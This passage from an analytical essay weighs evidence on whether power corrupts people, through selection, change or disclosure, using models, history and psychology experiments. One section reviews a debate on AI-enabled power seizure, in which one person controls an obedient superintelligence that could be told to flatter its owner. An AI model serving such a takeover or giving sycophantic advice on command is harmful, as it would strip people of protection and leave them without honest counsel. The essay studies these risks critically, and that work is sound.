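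His best example is police recruitment. A police department in the US state of Georgia advertised with men in military clothing, a tank, a smoke grenade and the logo of a comic-book vigilante. New Zealand's police made videos asking whether viewers cared enough to join, including one in which hidden cameras recorded who stopped to help a hungry boy. Klaas says that New Zealand then attracted a wider range of applicants who were more interested in public service, and that police violence fell. We would expect the change in applicants, but the fall in violence is harder to interpret, because a police force that rethinks its advertising may well be changing its training and leadership too.

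Unpleasant jobs can also end up with the wrong people in them. Klaas worries that abuse, fundraising and death threats drive decent people away from politics and leave it to those who want power enough to put up with all three.

His interviews can't show how much of the misconduct comes from selection. He noticed that former dictators are not a normal cross-section of the population, but he met them after they had ruled, so years of power could have produced their peculiarities.

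Still, selection can be very strong even when ruthless people are rare. Suppose that 2% of people are ruthless and that each of them is ten times as likely to win a contest for power as anyone else. Among every 100 entrants, the two ruthless people have the same combined chance of winning as 20 ordinary people, and the other 98 entrants are ordinary. Ruthless people therefore make up 20/118, or 17%, of the winners. If the winners then compete for a higher position and ruthlessness gives the same advantage, the ratio of ruthless to ordinary winners becomes 200 to 98, so 67% of the second contest's winners are ruthless.

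More generally, if a share *p* of people are ruthless and they are *k* times as likely to win, their share after *n* contests is

*p* *k*ⁿ / (*p* *k*ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

The result is very sensitive to *k*:

| How likely a ruthless person is to win, compared with anyone else | After one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Twice as likely | 4% | 8% | 14% |
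| Three times as likely | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Ten times as likely | 17% | 67% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the advantage is the same in every contest. It might well shrink, because ordinary people who win the first contest are probably tougher than average, and because ruthless people acquire a reputation. It might also grow if the later contests have fewer rules. Nobody has a good estimate of *k* for contests over supreme power, so the table mainly shows that a large majority of rulers could be ruthless even if very few people in the population are.

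In some settings *k* may be below one. Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, argue that groups give power to people who advance the group's interests, because subordinates can form alliances against anyone who doesn't. They describe studies by the psychologist Cameron Anderson and his colleagues of how hierarchies formed in a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed student residence. Outgoing students gained more status among their peers in the fraternity and the sorority. This is only modest support for the theory, because outgoing people aren't necessarily kind. But Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) reports that in another sorority study, the women who gained influence tended to have better social skills and look out for the whole group, while those who were domineering became the subject of gossip.

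If considerate people tend to win power in groups like these and then become less considerate, selection can't explain their later behaviour, which supports the change account. Keltner believes this is what happens, and that people lose the skills that brought them power. But in a student residence, everyone knows everyone else and nobody can use force. A general planning a coup needs the support of far fewer people and may care little about gossip.

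*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and four co-authors, 2017) compared every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden with the rest of the population. Its measures of ability included men's cognitive and leadership scores from military enlistment. The politicians were on average smarter and better suited to leadership than the people they represented. They also compared favourably with their own siblings, so family background doesn't fully explain the difference. The mix of social classes they came from roughly matched that of the population.

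These results are strong evidence against the idea that politics always attracts the incompetent, but weaker evidence against the idea that it attracts the ruthless. The study measured competence and social background, and someone who is clever and leads well may also be ruthless. Most of the people in the study were also local councillors in a stable democracy, where parties choose the candidates and office brings limited power. Sweden shows that a political system can select well on the measured traits, but it provides little evidence about who would win power in a system without voters or parties.

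In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applies the selection account to someone who takes over the world with the help of AI. He argues that we should expect this person to be morally worse than average, perhaps much worse, because people vary enormously in how moral they are, and those willing to seize power for themselves are more likely to have dark-triad traits. He therefore thinks we shouldn't ask how the average person would behave in that position, since the average person would not reach it.

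Davidson calls his note rough, and one of his remarks complicates the argument. He says that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on what they ultimately want. If so, most people who seize power will be willing to break rules, but some may have generous aims. They would still be dangerous, since someone who breaks rules to gain power may keep breaking them afterwards. But seizing power would select less strongly for cruelty than for lawlessness. Davidson also accepts, as Herd does, that a secure ruler would have fewer motives for cruelty.

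The argument is weaker for other routes to power. An engineer might happen to be in charge when a machine turns out to be far more capable than expected. That engineer has been through fewer contests than a dictator, though people at companies that build such machines also compete for promotion.

### Whether power only reveals people

Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, prefers to say that power reveals what a person wanted all along. People who are still seeking power have to hide whatever might make others reluctant to promote them. Once they have enough power, they can stop hiding it.

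In Caro's main example, Lyndon Johnson voted against every civil rights bill during his first twenty years in Congress, then as president pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Caro thinks Johnson's sympathy for people facing discrimination was sincere and long-standing, and connects it with the year he spent as a young man teaching poor Mexican-American children in Texas. If Caro is right, power let Johnson act on that sympathy rather than changing him in this respect.

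Almost any conduct can be made to fit this view. If Johnson had blocked the bill, a biographer could have found earlier evidence that he never cared. Johnson also had a new reason to support civil rights, because as president he answered to the whole country rather than just to Texans. We can test disclosure only if we record what someone is like before he gains power and then predict what he will do with it.

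Psychological research gives some support to disclosure. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson predicted that powerful people would behave more consistently with their own traits, and Sabey's comparison with caffeine implies much the same. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, think that power can profoundly change its holder and also frees people to express themselves. Both could be true of the same person. Someone who acts on a selfish impulse because nobody can object may find the next one easier to act on, and eventually develop new habits.

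The selection account also depends on something like disclosure. Voters and colleagues seldom knowingly promote a ruthless person, so if ruthless people keep winning power, many of them must be hiding their ruthlessness until they no longer have to.

Butterfield saw how hard it is to judge what a man's conduct reveals when nothing restrains him. He wrote that Napoleon had no government, law or fear of disapproval to hold him back. In Butterfield's view, we do not know that the king of Prussia would have been more moderate with the same freedom, or that we would have been, because our circumstances keep our desires small. If he was right, Napoleon's conduct might reveal as much about people in general as about Napoleon.

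### What each account predicts when chance assigns power

A list of bad rulers is consistent with all of these accounts. Suppose that power changes nobody, and that ruthless people misuse great power 90% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time. If ruthless people have a tenfold advantage in each of the two contests described above, about 64% of the winners would misuse their power. Suppose instead that nobody starts out ruthless, and power corrupts 64% of those who hold it. A historian would find the same proportion of bad rulers in both cases.

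Assigning the same power by lot would have different results in the two worlds. In the first, about 12% of the new rulers would misuse their power, because only 2% would be ruthless. In the second, 64% would still misuse it, because a lottery changes who gets power but not what power does to them.

The disclosure account predicts that people would differ more from each other once they had power, and that their earlier conduct would help to show which way each would go. The most useful evidence would be how they behaved when they thought nobody was watching. Such evidence would be of little use if power created the bad conduct from nothing. The disclosure account makes no single prediction about the average. If most people have selfish wishes that they normally suppress, rulers chosen by lot would behave about as badly as the change account predicts. If most people are suppressing generous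 wishes, those rulers might behave better than before.

A real lottery would probably give a result between the extremes. If 30% of those chosen by lot misused their power, compared with the 12% expected if power changed nobody, power itself would account for a rise of 18 percentage points. Selection would not explain all of the remaining gap between 30% and the 64% found among winners of the contests. Winners have usually spent years flattering patrons, breaking promises and defending themselves against rivals, and that experience may have changed them before they held any great power.

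## The claim that fully secure power would make people better

Seth Herd accepts that fighting for power makes people worse, but he thinks they would recover and keep improving if they won so completely that the fighting ended for good. He defended this view in August 2026 in a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who expects terrible results if one person or a few people control a superintelligence. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published. The debate bears on whether restricting very powerful AI to a few people would be less dangerous than spreading it widely, though both would prefer to do neither.

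### Herd's premises

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd calls a person "basically good" if they wish others more good than ill. He thinks the vast majority of people qualify, including most people classed as psychopaths. This standard is low enough to include a landowner who would quite like his workers to be happy but won't give up any income for it.

Herd blames competition and fear for most cruelty by the powerful, and his main example is serfdom in late imperial Russia. He thinks the nobles were mostly selfish and only rarely sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble facing financial ruin exploited his serfs harder to save his family. Herd says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, so the example helps explain his argument but is weak evidence for it. He also believes that people's characters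 depend on their circumstances far more than most of us assume. His argument needs this to be true, because otherwise better circumstances might improve a ruler's conduct without changing his character much.

Herd argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, unlike past rulers, would have nothing to fear from anyone. Herd also expects the ruler to get honest advice, because the superintelligence would flatter its owner only on request. A ruler who told it to soften its criticism would remember giving the order, whereas ordinary self-deception is mostly unconscious.

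Generosity would also require very little sacrifice. Suppose a nobleman cares about a stranger's welfare a thousandth as much as his own, and that cutting the dues of his hundred serfs would help each of them as much as it hurt him. Their total benefit matters to him only a tenth as much as his own loss, so he leaves the dues alone. Now suppose a man with the same values has a superintelligence that can make eight billion people rich. Their total benefit matters to him millions of times as much as a loss to himself equal to one person's gain, and he loses only the moment it takes to give the order. Real sympathy grows much more slowly than the number of people affected, but when helping takes so little, sympathy hardly needs to grow at all for him to do it.

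Herd expects character as well as conduct to improve over decades or centuries, as the ruler reflects, talks to other people and hears accusations of being a tyrant and a buffoon. He expects most people to end up with something like "libertarian utilitarianism", meaning that they would value everyone's freedom and wellbeing while keeping a large share of the resources for their own projects. He sums this up by saying that secure power "purifies", by which he means that a person's beliefs and values become more coherent. That is good only if they were good on balance to begin with. A sadist who became more coherent might become a more consistent sadist, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that nearly everyone is basically good.

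### Herd's estimates

Herd gives a 90 to 99% chance of good or very good outcomes if one person gains control over a superintelligence and holds it for as long as they want. He puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10%. He calls these guesses unreliable and far too uncertain to bet the future on. He is mainly predicting the eventual outcome, and accepts that the early years, or even centuries, could be rough. He thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because the others could dilute the wishes of an exceptionally bad member.

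The 1 to 10% estimate seems too low even on his own premises. He explains it as the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control, but he also lists ways other people could do permanent harm. A basically good ruler might make a huge moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of conscious machines, and never correct it. Another might want something strange, like an empty universe for the sake of solitude. These risks should be added to the risk from horrible people.

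The chance of getting a horrible person also depends on how strongly contests for power favour such people. If 1% of people are bad enough to worry Herd, the tenfold advantage from the earlier illustration of selection would make them 50% of the winners after two contests. They would stay below 10% only if their advantage in each contest were less than about 3.3 to one. Herd thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average, which amounts to assuming that the advantage is small. He may be right, but he doesn't show it, and the estimate is very sensitive to the size of the advantage.

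### Cousin_it's case and other objections

Cousin_it thinks Herd dismisses history too easily. He says that the less accountable a ruler was, the worse his subjects usually fared, and gives the example of Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while brutalising the Congolese. He agrees that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone, but isn't reassured, because such a ruler might be able to create beings he liked better than us, or keep only the people he preferred. A ruler who sincerely wanted to do good could still force his religion or ideology on everyone. And if several rulers with superintelligences competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win.

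He also doubts that a ruler would accept honest advice. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he expects them to demand AI that doesn't second-guess them. Herd partly concedes this, admitting that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions and that a ruler might tell his AI to be sycophantic for the same reason. This is a significant concession, because if the ruler can switch honesty off, the honest adviser improves only rulers who already want to hear the truth.

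A commenter on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* compared the argument to saying that real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter argued that a cruel ruler is no less cruel because he wanted money or sex. Most of us could snatch a weaker person's purse, but decent people don't. Herd answered that people need only have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer be a motive for someone whose AI could produce whatever he wanted. I think the commenter is right about what the nobles' conduct says about their character, and Herd is right that even a selfish man may be generous when he gives up nothing by it. Their real disagreement is over whether a ruler with such an AI would have to give anything up to be generous.

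Physical safety also doesn't stop people from competing for esteem. Another reader pointed out that many people today are in very little physical danger and still worry constantly about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore try to control culture to keep people's opinion of him high. Herd replied that this worry is much milder than the fear that a rival will torture your family, and that the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. He thinks forced admiration would lose most of its appeal. That's plausible for some people, but many rulers have accepted forced admiration for decades.

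One of Herd's critics argued that comfort breeds complacency. People often examine their lives only after something has gone wrong and distraction has stopped working. A ruler with a superintelligence would have better distractions than anyone in history and nothing forcing him to give them up. The approach-inhibition theory partly supports this criticism, because it implies that the safety Herd is counting on might make a ruler worse at learning from criticism. Safety could also free a kind ruler to act on his kindness, so the theory doesn't refute Herd, but it gives no reason to expect an unkind ruler to improve.

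Herd's reliance on long stretches of time is also less convincing if the ruler can alter his own mind for the worse, because time guarantees improvement only if such changes can always be undone. He might delete his empathy when it seemed like a weakness, and afterwards have no wish to restore it. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of starting to examine his values seriously and a 1% chance of making an irreversible change for the worse, and that whichever happens first settles the outcome. The chance of a good result is then two in three, and giving him a million years instead of a thousand makes practically no difference.

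A more optimistic writer answered that a properly designed AI would refuse to make an irreversible change that its owner didn't understand and would have rejected if he had. This would help a great deal, but only by limiting the owner's power, which would then no longer be absolute.

Finally, the critics thought Herd had assumed, rather than proved, that people would converge on kind values. Herd finds it hard to believe that someone would choose a dull or selfish future and never change his mind. One critic compared him to a Christian who can't imagine anyone living forever without turning to God. Most people don't care much about making their values coherent, and an AI might truthfully tell the ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

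A separate argument for convergence is that people want the company of real equals, and that knowing someone better increases our capacity for affection more than our capacity for hatred. An emperor who remained human for thousands of years might therefore come to care about more and more people. Sceptics replied that a racist with a hand-picked circle of racist friends need never get to know anyone else, and that many people divorce the person they know best. The argument concerns such long periods that no human life could show whether it is right.

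Herd replied to the critic that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's existing goodwill would be enough. This position is easier to defend because it depends only on generosity that requires little sacrifice, not on centuries of moral growth. But by taking it, Herd gives up the claim that secure power makes people better.

### A bandit who expects to stay

We can study whether rulers govern better when they expect to keep power for longer, although nobody can observe a ruler after a thousand years of reflection. The best-known argument that they do comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he asks why people in 1920s China preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them continually, to roving bandits who robbed them and left. He argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave his victims anything,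 whereas a "stationary bandit", who stays in one place and keeps other thieves out, earns more if his victims have a reason to keep producing.

As an invented example, suppose the people of a province produce 100 units when untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces this by one unit once they have had time to adjust.

| Tax rate | People produce | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
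| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who expects to stay for decades, and cares only about revenue, sets the tax rate at 50% and collects 25 a year. If he expects a coup before the next harvest, he gets more by taking this year's whole crop of 50, which is already in the barns. The farmers will plant nothing next year, but he expects to have lost power by then. If his only choices are to take everything once or to keep the rate at 50%, taking everything brings in more whenever he expects to last less than two years.

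The same reasoning applies to property. Olson says that a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield during his time in power. Imagine a mill worth 100 that earns 20 a year and is taxed at 50%, which brings the ruler 10 a year. Ignoring interest, he should seize it if he expects to rule for less than ten years. In the African and Near Eastern countries that *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) studied, about 89% of rulers survived in office from one year to the next. Such a ruler can expect about nine years of taxes, worth 91, so he takes the mill. If his annual chance of survival rose to 95%, he could expect twenty years of taxes, worth 200, and would leave it alone.

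This supports Herd's premise that security improves rule. But in the model, the improvement soon stops. A ruler who is safe for a thousand years sets the same 50% tax as one who is safe for thirty, and his subjects still keep only a quarter of what they could have produced without him. Olson thinks real autocrats behaved like this, and cites the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain as rulers who collected as much as they could.

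He contrasts the autocrat with a ruling majority that also earns its living in the economy it taxes. If such a majority earned a third of the province's income and kept all the tax revenue, the tax rate that would make it richest would be 25%, because higher taxes would cut its own earnings. People are better off under the majority than under the autocrat, even though the majority is just as selfish.

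Even a fully secure autocrat cannot be held to a promise not to seize property, because no court is strong enough to enforce it. His subjects therefore always have some reason to invest less. Olson writes that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts.

### Heirs and long-serving dictators

A king with an accepted heir may care about the distant future even when he is old. Olson suggests that subjects therefore had good reason to mean "long live the king" and to support dynasties, even though the king's son was almost never the most talented person for the job. Having no accepted heir was often worse. An absolute ruler can't allow any independent body strong enough to choose his successor, because it could also remove him, so many dictatorships have no reliable way to settle who comes next.

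The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested part of this in *Delivering Stability* (2014), using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to be deposed where the eldest son inherited than under other succession rules. A young heir has time to wait for his father to die, and nobles who know who will reign next have less reason to back a rival. The finding suggests that rulers can become safer by settling the succession. To learn whether safety also made them treat their subjects better, we would need to know whether the safer monarchs taxed less, killed fewer people or kept their promises more often.

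Evidence on long-serving rulers seems at first to count against Herd. Papaioannou and van Zanden compared annual economic growth in 58 countries from 1960 to 2009 with how long each ruler had been in office by then. Each additional year in office went with about 0.13 percentage points less annual growth, after allowing for investment, population growth and several other factors. After twenty years, that comes to 2.6 points a year, more than the average growth rate in their data. Longer rule also went with higher inflation and weaker democratic institutions.

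The pattern was strongest under single-party regimes and in young states. In states with a long history, it seemed to disappear, perhaps because older states have institutions that restrain the ruler. There was no clear effect in oil-producing countries, where the price of oil may matter more to growth than anything the ruler does. The analysis assumes that growth doesn't affect how long a ruler stays in office, but Papaioannou and van Zanden note that a failing economy makes a coup more likely. If coups mainly remove rulers with bad economic records, the true harm from long rule could be greater than the estimate.

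But years in office are a poor measure of security. A dictator in his thirtieth year in power may be old, ill and surrounded by people planning for his death. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that such a ruler may start to behave like a roving bandit because he has little time left. They also blame officials' fear of bringing him bad news, which eventually makes him distrust good news too. Herd could accept both explanations, because a ruler who didn't age and whose AI told him the truth would have neither problem.

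The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), attributes the harm partly to bad information and partly to a "winner effect" that changes the dictator's personality. He would have more trouble with the second explanation, because if years of winning change people for the worse, a ruler who can never lose might change the most. But we can't tell from growth figures how much of the damage comes from personality and how much from ignorance or a short horizon. The study is therefore good evidence that long rule usually fails to improve government, but only weak evidence about what secure rule would do.

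### Subjects whom the ruler does not need

Even if someone found that secure rulers governed well, it wouldn't follow that they cared about their subjects. In the province above, the ruler receives half of any extra income, so a canal that costs him 10 and raises income by 30 earns him 15. Both a kind ruler and an indifferent one would build it. If we thought beforehand that half of all rulers were indifferent, seeing the canal shouldn't change our estimate.

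If machines produced everything the ruler wants and his subjects' work were no longer worth taxing, he would get nothing back from the canal. An indifferent ruler would then stop building, while a kind one might continue. The two behave differently only once they no longer need anyone, and almost all the evidence on revenue-seeking rulers comes from the time when they did. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher does that whether or not he is fond of them, so his past care would be a poor guide to how he would treat them if the land became more valuable for something else.

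*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) examines whether some autocracies grow quickly because their leaders care about their people's long-term interests. It finds that autocracies, although their growth rates vary more, are no more likely than democracies to do exceptionally well on wider development. For any given level of long-term benevolence, at least as large a share of democracies as of autocracies reaches it. The paper concludes that the fast growth of some autocracies probably comes from the regime's self-interest. If so, even the best economic records of past autocrats are little evidence of how they would have treated people who were no use to them.

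People are sometimes safer when the powerful have no use for their labour. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer other bands or keep slaves, because captives didn't produce enough to make guarding them worthwhile. This fits Herd's view that exploitation ends when it no longer benefits the exploiter. But being useless as labour protects people only if they have nothing else the ruler wants. The early United States, in Cousin_it's example, didn't need the labour of Native Americans but did want their land.

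Herd thinks a ruler with a superintelligence could get all the land and materials he wanted without taking anyone else's, and asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. Olson, considering a more modest version of this question, observed that an autocrat's consumption isn't limited by how much he can eat or wear. Palaces are expensive, but most of the burden autocrats place on society comes from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger domains. A ruler without rivals would have little use for an army. But prestige and grand projects have no obvious upper limit, and a ruler who had found a use for every galaxy would see leaving one for other people as a sacrifice.

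We would learn more from what secure rulers spent on people who could never repay them, such as the incurably ill. Medieval kings founded hospitals for the poor and sick, but many kings also hoped the patients would pray for their souls.

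## What happens when power or money is handed out by chance

Kings who founded hospitals had inherited or fought for their thrones, so we can't infer from their conduct what an ordinary person would have done in their place. Psychologists, however, often put randomly chosen students in charge of other students. Lotteries also make people rich at random, and chance largely decides who wins a very close election for public office.

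When power or money is handed out by chance, ruthless people are about equally common among those who receive it and those who don't, provided both groups are large enough. This removes the effect of selection, as in the earlier example of rulers chosen by lot. A psychologist made the same point to Medical Xpress (2013) about an experiment on randomly chosen students.

However, a difference between the groups doesn't show why power mattered. The people who received it might have become more selfish, stopped hiding selfishness they already had, or faced a bigger temptation without changing at all.

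### Managers of imaginary workers

The American psychologist David Kipnis ran the best-known early experiment in 1972. He asked 28 business students to manage workers by sending them messages. Half the students could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer or fire them, while the other half could only persuade them. The workers didn't exist, and Kipnis had decided their output in advance.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that managers with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion only 32 times. The other managers always used persuasion, but this comparison means little because they had no other option. More interestingly, the managers with powers rated their workers lower and were less likely to think the workers had motivated themselves. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with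 79% of the others.

If each group had 14 students, those percentages represent 5 and 11 students. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 18, so it is fairly weak evidence. The managers' view of their workers' motives may also have been reasonable. If you promise someone more money and he then works hard, it's hard to tell whether he would have done so anyway.

MacLellan found no published replication of Kipnis's experiment and tried one himself with seven students, too few for a conclusive result. He reported that managers with formal powers used them in only one of 12 attempts. But he seems to have counted only threats, because he also says that every manager with powers offered a worker a two-dollar raise. Raises were among the powers in Kipnis's experiment, so MacLellan's managers may have behaved much like Kipnis's.

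### Leaders who divide money

Later researchers used real followers and real money. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and chose once, anonymously, from three or four ways of dividing money.

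By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, in which case the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and took 180 from the followers. Judging by the payments, 50 points were worth about $2.80 and 150 points about $8.40.

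Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), used nearly the same game and analysed the choices of 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows the share of leaders who enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The first column contains estimates from a statistical model, and the second contains shares calculated from raw counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
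|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, the fourth option made leaders much more likely to enrich themselves. In the second, it raised the share who did so from 25% to 51%. But having more followers mattered only in the first experiment, where the share rose by about 20 percentage points. The raw counts in the second give a 95% confidence interval for this effect from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 13, which excludes a rise as large as the first experiment's.

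The leaders in the second experiment answered questions about moral dilemmas between learning their role and dividing the money. This may have put them in a more scrupulous mood, and could explain why they generally took less. The result for the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 12 to 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to be anonymous.

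Even in the first experiment, the effect of extra followers is hard to interpret. When a leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one.

The fourth option gave leaders more discretion, but it also offered them three times as much money. Bendahan and colleagues tried to deal with this by keeping the exchange rate constant, so that followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. In their model, a leader who takes more than others find acceptable gains *l* and suffers guilt of *a* for each extra unit. He breaks the norm if *l* is greater than *a*, whatever the amount on offer. A larger prize at the same exchange rate therefore shouldn't lead more leaders to break the norm unless power has reduced *a*, their sensitivity to guilt.

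But guilt may also have a fixed part, *F*, which a person feels on crossing the line at all. A leader who takes *x* units more than the norm allows then does so only if

(*l* − *a*)*x* > *F*.

A larger *x* can tempt someone whose sensitivity to guilt hasn't changed. Many people who wouldn't cheat a stranger for $2.80 might do it for $8.40. The longer list of options may also have made the ordinary selfish choice look moderate. The economist John List showed in 2007 that people in a similar game give less when they can also take money. So although the fourth option clearly made leaders behave worse, we can't tell how much of this came from a change in the leaders themselves.

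A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before learning their roles, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. Each leader began with one follower. Seventy-two leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers after the fifth round and a very selfish option after the tenth.

Most leaders had rejected the selfish choice beforehand. In this group, 47% of leaders whose power stayed the same never made that choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of leaders who gained power. The leaders whose power stayed the same behaved about as well at the end as at the beginning, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. The larger change came when the more profitable option appeared, which could again be an effect of temptation.

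Power made leaders with both high and low testosterone more selfish, but the effect was more than twice as strong in those with high testosterone. Mead and her colleagues (2018) looked for a similar pattern in 206 people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told everyone that they had earned the best leadership score but made only half of them the boss of a group task, so both groups received the same praise. Being the boss increased the entitled and exploitative side of narcissism, mainly in people with high testosterone. In both studies, the researchers measured testosterone but didn't assign it, so a related trait might be responsible. Both samples are also rather small for testing whether power affects some people more than others.

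### Whether power brings out earlier character

Under the disclosure account, people's earlier character should matter more once they have power. Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues tested something close to this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured "moral identity", meaning how important it is to someone to have traits such as being caring or fair. In a survey of working adults and an experiment with students, feeling powerful was linked to more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour in people with a strong one.

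Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes research on 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time they felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved their chance of winning $100, but taking too many risked emptying the pool.

After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points regardless of how strong their moral identity was. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Writing about power therefore created a gap of about two points between the groups but, if they were equally common, left the average unchanged, as the disclosure account predicts.

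Other experiments had similar results. In a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh, participants who cared about other people's needs used power to give themselves more of the work, while those who expected something in return for their help gave more of the work to others. Nautilus reports that feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish but Asian Americans less selfish. Perhaps people act on what they have learned to associate with power, which for some is responsibility.

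Bendahan and colleagues, however, found in their second experiment that honesty didn't protect leaders from becoming more selfish as they gained power, though honest leaders behaved better at first. These leaders had repeated, real chances to take money from others, while DeCelles's students only remembered having power. This makes the honesty result somewhat more relevant to real leaders, though it comes from only one experiment.

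### What is left of the Stanford prison experiment

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a mock prison and randomly assigned 24 students to be guards or prisoners. He had planned to run the experiment for two weeks, but stopped after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. For decades, textbooks used it as evidence that power can quickly make normal people cruel.

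Thibault Le Texier examined the archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the staff had given the guards detailed instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that many of the rules came from a mock prison students had run earlier. The guards thought they were helping to run the experiment and didn't know Zimbardo was studying them too. When one guard held back, the student acting as warden urged him to be tougher. One of the harshest guards later said he had been playing a part based on a prison film.

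The volunteers may have been unusual too. In 2007, the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland ran two versions of a newspaper advertisement for a study, only one of which mentioned "prison life". On average, people who answered the prison version were more aggressive, authoritarian and narcissistic, and less empathetic. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it only makes the people in the two roles similar to each other.

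It seems clear that some guards treated prisoners badly and others did not. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally. That conclusion is uncertain, because the guards may have differed mainly in how willing they were to do what the staff wanted. The experiment is better evidence about obedience, or about what people will do for a cause they think worthwhile, than about what they do with power when no one is directing them.

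A later mock prison supports this reading. In 2001, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran one for the BBC without telling the guards how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority and couldn't agree on how to use it, and within a week the prisoners had overthrown them. However, the guards may have restrained themselves because they were being filmed for television.

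### Remembering power is not the same as having it

In many experiments on power, including DeCelles's, participants write about a time when they had power over someone instead of being given any, and the researchers look for effects on what they do next. In one experiment from *From power to action* (2003), 66 people wrote about having power or being subject to it, and then sat in front of an annoying fan. Those who had written about having power were more likely to do something about it. In another experiment, people who had written about having power were more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether the action was good or bad for others. Even at face value, these results show only that power makes people more likely to act, which doesn't mean they behave worse.

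Giurge and colleagues, following Sturm and Antonakis, point out that such tasks can reveal to participants what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just written about being the boss may guess that he ought to act like one. Many experiments also compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, so any difference might arise because feeling powerless made one group timid. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed the literature with these neglected participants in mind.

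Some well-known findings about feeling powerful have not held up well in replications. An experiment from 2006 suggested that people who remember having power become worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large collaboration between laboratories, repeated one version of it in 2016 with about 3,400 people and found no reliable effect. Another popular way to make people feel powerful was to have them stand in an expansive "power pose". In 2015, Eva Ranehill and her colleagues tried it on 200 people, who felt more powerful but didn't take more risks. Dana Carney, who led the original study, said the following year that she no longer believed in the effect. In the preregistered work on reputation mentioned earlier, researchers had trouble making people feel powerful by the usual methods.

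Some famous findings have hardly been tested. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Keltner and a colleague put one person in each group of three in charge at random, then brought in five cookies. The person in charge was more likely to take the last one, and ate with his mouth open. Keltner's 2003 paper lists this study as an unpublished manuscript.

The two 2025 meta-analyses discussed earlier cover far more people than any single experiment, but averaging published results still exaggerates the effect if journals mostly publish successes. An experiment with 20 people in each group normally reaches statistical significance only if the groups differ by at least about 0.64 standard deviations. If journals published only such successes, the average published effect would be larger than 0.64 even if the true effect were 0.1. Researchers can try to correct for this, but they have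 to guess how many failed experiments went unpublished. The general pattern in the meta-analyses may well be right, but their estimates of its size are probably too high.

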